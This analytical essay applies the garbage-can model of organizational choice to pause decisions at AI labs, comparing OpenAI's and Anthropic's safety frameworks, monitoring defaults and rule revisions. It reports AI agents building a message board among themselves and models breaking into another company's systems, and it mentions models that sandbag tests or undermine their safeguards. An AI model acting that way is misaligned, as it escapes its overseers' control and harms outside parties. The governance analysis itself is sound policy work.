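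Accidents can still matter when competition is close, because the narrower the gaps between labs, the more their order can depend on small delays. Amodei puts American frontier labs within a few months of each other. If one of them leads by two months and an accident delays its training by six weeks, it loses about two thirds of its lead, and the next lab may get a strong model to customers first. A company that wrongly decides not to stop could gain the same six weeks.

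Accidents of that size matter less to how much time the world has to make AI safe. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical capability levels. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A few weeks gained or lost to a missed meeting are minor by either standard, unless something irreversible happens in those weeks.

### Dates and directions

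OpenAI's reversal in November 2023 suggests that chance can allow a decision that more lasting forces then undo. Temporarily empty board seats had let the directors dismiss Altman. The employees' loyalty and the company's need for money and computing power brought him back within days, and those forces would have been present whichever directors had voted.

If a cautious majority happened to attend one meeting and paused a large run, the pause might also be short-lived, because the company would still face pressure from customers, investors and rivals the following week. A missed chance to pause can be temporary too. OpenAI let its tests continue after the warnings of May and June 2026, then halted them in July when the evidence became harder to ignore. Such accidents may change the dates of a company's decisions more than its overall direction.

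This is one case about the choice of a chief executive, so it supports the idea only modestly. The reversal also did not restore everything, because most of the directors who had voted against Altman lost their seats. The date of a decision can also matter a great deal. In the weeks between OpenAI's first warnings and its halt, its models broke into another company.

Anthropic's filing may strengthen stable forces further. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. At OpenAI, a similar alliance of leaders and staff prevailed over the directors without any formal right to do so. Directors chosen by Anthropic's trust would presumably weigh the risk of being overruled before voting for a pause that the founders and employees opposed. But Anthropic's employees may well favor caution. According to a count Mowshowitz quotes, nearly 10 percent of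 them had signed the July letter by the evening of its release, compared with about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its DeepMind lab.

### The missing records

Most public information is about cases in which a company paused. A researcher can't calculate the variance ratio from these cases alone, because Var(pause) is zero when every decision is a pause. The researcher also needs near-misses, in which someone raised a similar warning and the work continued. Without them, a lab that pauses for one in ten serious warnings looks the same as a lab that pauses for all of them.

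About ten strong and ten weak warnings would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 90 percent against 10, but a researcher would need nearly 400 of each to detect 55 percent against 45 reliably. No lab makes that many decisions about large training runs. Labs do make many smaller decisions, such as whether to halt a test or withdraw a faulty training environment, and these could provide enough cases if managers handle them in roughly the same way as the large ones.

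Each warning would need a date and a rating of its strength, recorded before anyone knew the outcome. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May, for example, looks more alarming now than it may have then. Outside evaluators working inside a company could provide these ratings. Amodei's September proposal would have them report incidents and assess both the company's training process and its finished models, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. His later outline for a law, which Lifland quotes, would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Those assessments would cover the runs that went ahead, which public reports of serious incidents would mostly miss.

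Minutes would show who attended, which alternatives they discussed and whether anyone mentioned the warning. They would help less if most of the discussion took place elsewhere. The directors who dismissed Altman prepared the decision privately, so the minutes of OpenAI's scheduled board meetings would probably have left out most of their discussion.

The best evidence about timing would come from comparing similar warnings raised before and after an unrelated change. If the head of safety was ill for one launch review and present for the next, and the company released the first model but held back the second, the difference would be hard to attribute to evidence, rivals or the chief executive. For competition, an outside order that slows a rival is more informative than a voluntary slowdown, because a rival that chooses to slow down may be reacting to the same danger. The US government's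 June directive against two of Anthropic's models removed some of the pressure on other labs for twenty days without any decision by Anthropic. Dated records from those labs could show whether they used the time to be more careful or to catch up.

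## Rules that tie warnings to decisions in advance

A lab can try to settle in advance where a warning goes and who has to act on it. In the 1972 simulation, Cohen and colleagues filled in the access structure and the decision structure, two tables of ones and zeros, before each run began. A safety framework does something similar when it links a test result to an occasion for deciding and names the people who decide. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes its framework this way, so the comparison is an interpretation.

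### OpenAI's route from test result to chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. The framework covers only severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

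The procedure starts with automated tests, which staff run before a deployment. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or recommend deeper research. The group also weighs other evidence, so a high score does not automatically mean that the model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. When a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

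The chief executive or a delegate can decide without the advisory group, and the text rules out any power for the group to "filibuster". The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. A board committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the full board can reverse. Any employee may report a suspected violation or request a summary of the test results.

Under one provision, staff can request a fast track if a severe risk develops quickly, and the group's chair then arranges an immediate response with the leadership. A problem can therefore create its own choice opportunity, but only if someone recognizes it as severe. For example, a team that sees a message board among AI agents as a curiosity will not request a fast track.

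The procedure also needs people to run it, and it is disputed whether OpenAI still has them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's scheduled reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, relies more on a schedule. It also lists thresholds, such as a model's ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. But it separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations.

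Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's halt rule is a commitment to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. A finding that a model is dangerous would therefore not trigger the delay without evidence about competitors.

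Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which provides a regular occasion for a decision. Company experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

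The board and the trust can block a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, in which case both must approve it. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, the reports also let Anthropic signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. Such a warning would be public but would not block the decision.

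In garbage-can terms, the Risk Report is a choice opportunity that recurs whether or not anything is wrong. This gives people a regular occasion to raise worries that nobody thinks urgent enough for a special meeting. At least 200 employees receive the full text, which gives many people a chance to notice an omission.

If Anthropic determines between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analyzed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Because the 30 days begin with that determination rather than with the first evidence, an ambiguous sign can remain a latent problem for as long as nobody makes the determination.

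A forecast can also trigger the policy. Anthropic counts its threshold for AI research as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of November 10 in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. A forecast gives a company more time to prepare than a test of a finished model, but it leaves more room to argue about whether the threshold has been met.

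### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use one extensively internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety procedures and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

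The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define how much risk they will accept, and to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. This is the closest of the three to a rule about pausing, although each company decides what is acceptable.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the California law and the EU code. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its top tier for cyberattacks has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold but omits the instruction to halt development. Instead, under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and may approve further development where the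 risk is acceptable.

OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. The framework's strictest rule about training therefore appears to be a voluntary promise that regulators could not easily enforce. Anthropic's policy is also voluntary, and the company addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

The legal document makes unannounced changes harder. OpenAI must present material updates to a committee of its foundation's board, and publish them with its reasons within 30 days.

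### What happens if nobody decides

The 1972 program records some choices as unmade but doesn't specify what the organization does in the meantime. If a university hasn't agreed on a new dean, the post stays empty. At an AI company, the result depends on the default. While the company is undecided, training goes on if it continues until someone stops it, and the company holds a model back if release needs approval.

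Suppose a warning comes up during a training run, and the people responsible have a 60 percent chance of deciding in time whether to stop the run. When they do decide, they stop it half the time. If the run continues by default, 30 percent of warnings lead to a stop. If the run stops by default until they clear it, 70 percent do, because the 40 percent of cases without a decision also count as stops. The evidence and everyone's judgment are the same under both rules. The difference between the two rates always equals the chance that nobody decides, so defaults matter most in organizations that often fail to decide, which are the ones the garbage-can model describes best.

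A default also determines who has to make an effort. If training continues automatically, the people who are worried must find time and allies and arrange a meeting. Stopping it automatically shifts that work to the people who want to resume, who usually have a deadline to motivate them.

However, requiring approval does not protect against a decision by oversight. If a chief executive approves a release before any concern reaches the meeting, a rule that holds the model back when no decision is made never applies.

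Under OpenAI's framework, work on a model continues by default below the Critical threshold and halts by default above it. The halt depends on somebody finding that the model is Critical, which could take weeks of testing. OpenAI's legal framework partly addresses this by describing a second default, for inconclusive evidence. The company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. It did much the same with Astra on August 7, when it paused some work before establishing that the model was Critical.

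### Thirty minutes and fourteen days

Two rules that the companies announced in 2026 set defaults with a clock. They have little else in common.

| | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary | The end of a new frontier model's training |
| Who has to act | The safety, security and research teams | Nobody |
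| What the company does if nobody decides | Pauses the activity | May start using the model for capabilities research |

OpenAI described its rule on August 18. Automated monitors watch training and tests in which capable models use tools. If the monitors identify a likely breach of a critical boundary, they page the three teams. Unless the teams conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI separately aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the first sign, so about an hour could pass between that sign and the pause.

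The rule reverses the burden of proof. The June 27 alarm was not a false alarm, so if the rule had applied that day and the alarm had received the highest priority, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had to pause the test instead of advising that it could go on. They also would not have had to judge how serious the activity was, which they got wrong.

False alarms are the obvious drawback. Suppose that one alert in 50 is real, and that the teams can clear 90 percent of the false ones within half an hour. They will then stop about five activities unnecessarily for each justified pause. After several unnecessary pauses, staff may become too quick to call the next alert false.

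People also have to practice stopping, as aircraft carrier crews do. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority and turned to continuously attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. Such attacks can test whether an alarm goes off, but they are less likely to show whether three teams woken at night would agree to stop an expensive training run.

The duty to pause falls on all three teams, so each may assume that another is dealing with an alert. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests internal rules that put one named person in charge of responding to evidence of misaligned behavior, with the power to withdraw models from internal use. That person could be asleep or on a plane, so the rules would also need to name a deputy.

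OpenAI has since made one kind of stop automatic. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company announced on November 18 that it trains models without a connection to the internet, and that its systems stop the work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research jobs, it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. In terms of the garbage-can model, the automatic stop needs no participants and so doesn't depend on who is available, though people still have to decide when to restart.

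Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research applies even if nobody suspects a problem or calls a meeting. The fixed wait keeps the decision open long enough for late concerns to arrive, unlike the hypothetical release review that closed one period too early.

The two-week wait helps only with problems that somebody finds before it ends, and Anthropic's own April incident went undetected for much longer. If nobody examines the model during the wait, the company still starts using the model by oversight, only two weeks later.

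The length of the wait is a matter of choice. Rojas notes that Amodei recommends at least 60 days for legislation. The AI Futures Project suggests that, for AI research, companies be allowed to use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A longer wait leaves more time for problems to surface, but also gives people who want to use the model more reason to seek an exception. Amodei includes speed limits on self-improvement among five principles for a law, and a company would find a legal limit harder to waive than one it set itself as an experiment.

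### The cost of a reserved route

A safety framework resembles specialized access in the 1972 simulation. Specialized access resolved problems best, but it left them latent for longer and usually slowed decisions. If the comparison holds, a lab with a strict framework should deal well with the dangers on its list, but it should take longer to decide and leave other worries unaddressed until a suitable decision comes up.

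Two features of OpenAI's framework are reasons to expect better than that. Unlike the 1972 program and Fioretti and Lomi's version, it gives staff the job of taking problems, in the form of test results, to the group that has to consider them. It also commits the company to review its safeguards again if evidence suggests they aren't working, whereas the 1972 program never reopens a closed choice.

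The slower decisions are harder to avoid, because one advisory group handles so many of the steps. It reviews test reports and safeguards, approves the descriptions of each danger, decides which models the framework covers, and considers changes to the framework. OpenAI cites more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests. Those tests save the testers' time, but the group still has to interpret the results, and Glynn and colleagues' queueing model suggests that the group's delays would grow sharply as it approached full capacity.

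A company may respond to slow reviews by loosening the timetable, as Anthropic did in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). After finishing a round of tests three days past its three-month limit, it extended the interval to six months because, it said, hurried testing gives worse results. Both the delay and the explanation are believable, but the change also meant that a dangerous new ability could go untested for twice as long.

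### Dangers that are not on the list

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for it to cause harm, the company must be able to measure it, and the harm must be severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring that a danger be measurable makes sense for a rule based on tests, but it excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

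OpenAI puts some of these dangers on a second list of subjects for research. The list includes models that deliberately do badly in tests and models that undermine the safeguards around them. These dangers can affect how OpenAI treats a model that is already over a threshold, but they have no thresholds of their own and cannot trigger a halt by themselves.

The July breach was largely a danger of this sort. The alarm was about what models had done, while the thresholds concern their capabilities, and the damage to Hugging Face was far below the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI stopped the work as a response to a security incident. The 30-minute rule, which is based on a model's behavior, now covers part of what the thresholds miss.

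What goes on a list also depends on who writes it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Its legal framework includes harmful manipulation as one of four categories of risk, though OpenAI calls the approach exploratory. The legal framework has no halt rule, and the Preparedness Framework, which has one, leaves this danger out.

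A company could also create danger by releasing models so quickly that nobody has time to learn from one before the next arrives, even if each is safe enough by itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set out policies on the speed of research, because rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough.

The level of a threshold also matters. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the framework's 2025 version, called the Critical threshold for cyberattacks extremely high. Astra reached that threshold less than a year and a half after OpenAI published the 2025 version. The halt rule had never applied before then, although weaker models had already broken into another company's systems.

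Anthropic tries to avoid these gaps by recommending that developers make a strong argument for safety, which can cover dangers nobody foresaw, instead of passing a fixed set of tests. But Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment. Similarly, according to the commentary on OpenAI's text, it was very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse had to provide. A precise trigger misses dangers its writers did not imagine, but a broad one leaves people to argue about whether it applies, and the outcome then depends again on who takes part.

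### Companies can rewrite their rules

The main objection to such rules is that a company can change them when they become inconvenient. OpenAI did say in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the text again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out that level for Astra, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework. On September 1, it designated Astra as Critical, apparently under the old text.

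OpenAI had reasons for the revision. According to Axios, much of the document dated from 2023, and models were now approaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it was written. OpenAI wanted the new version to cover training as well as deployment. A revision was also needed because the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard, and the text did not contain one.

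The rule tied the warning to a decision about what the rule should be. OpenAI wrote the standard when it already had a model that would have to meet it, and the pressure to finish presumably grew with each week of delay.

Whether OpenAI followed the halt rule in the meantime is also debatable. Some work on Astra continued in August under stricter controls, while OpenAI was still defining its requirements. A strict reader could call this further development without a finished standard. OpenAI could answer that the work it allowed already met the new requirements, and that it had not yet found the model to be Critical. The text does not settle this, and the people who would normally interpret it work for OpenAI.

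An earlier revision, in April 2025, loosened the rules for release. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, and that the revision allowed it to release even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. To relax its requirements in this way, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune found experts divided, with several praising the company for publishing the update at all.

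Anthropic's changes follow a similar pattern. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect at that time, still tied thresholds to required safeguards and committed the company to reduce the risk promptly if it could not put the safeguards in place immediately.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, including its commitment to pause. The company's argument about less careful rivals is serious, but Anthropic could have made it since the policy's first version in 2023, and adopted it when the old threshold was getting close. The timing doesn't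 prove that the threshold caused the change, since a company has little reason to reconsider a rule that is years from applying.

Some revisions improved the rules. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But frequent changes, even improvements, make it harder to compare one report with the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new definitions for two thresholds and new review rules since the previous report.

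The two companies also differ in who can change the rules. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews a proposal and the chief executive decides, so the person bound by the rule can rewrite it unless the board steps in. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Even with this extra step, Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

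A rule that a lab can rewrite may still do some good. A lab without a rule can ignore a warning simply by not discussing it, whereas changing a rule requires somebody to propose the change, get it approved and publish it, which gives opponents a chance to object. The protection would be stronger if a new version applied only to models whose training had not yet begun, because then nobody could relax a rule to suit a model already in development.

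### Cohen and March's advice

Rules leave many decisions open, including the decision to change the rules. Cohen and March offered advice for such situations in *Leadership and Ambiguity* (1974), their study of American college presidents. Their tactics work as well for someone who wants a pause as for someone who wants to prevent one.

Cohen and March recommended spending time on a decision, because most participants have little time for any one decision. Someone who reads the test results, drafts the summary and stays until the end of the meeting gains more influence than their rank would suggest. That person could be a safety researcher with evidence of deception or a product manager with a launch plan.

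They also recommended persistence, because a proposal that fails today may succeed next month before a different group of people, and one that passes may later be reversed in the same way. A researcher who loses the argument over one training run can raise it again at the next, and an executive who has had to accept a pause can ask every week whether to resume.

Their third suggestion was to supply other garbage cans. People bring unrelated problems to whatever decision is open, so someone who wants a clear decision on one matter should offer attractive places to discuss the others. A researcher might arrange a separate meeting on prices and computing power, so that the launch review has time for the test results. The product manager might use the same tactic by proposing a working group on the long-term future of AI safety, and the researcher's concerns about next week's launch could end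 up there instead of in the launch review.
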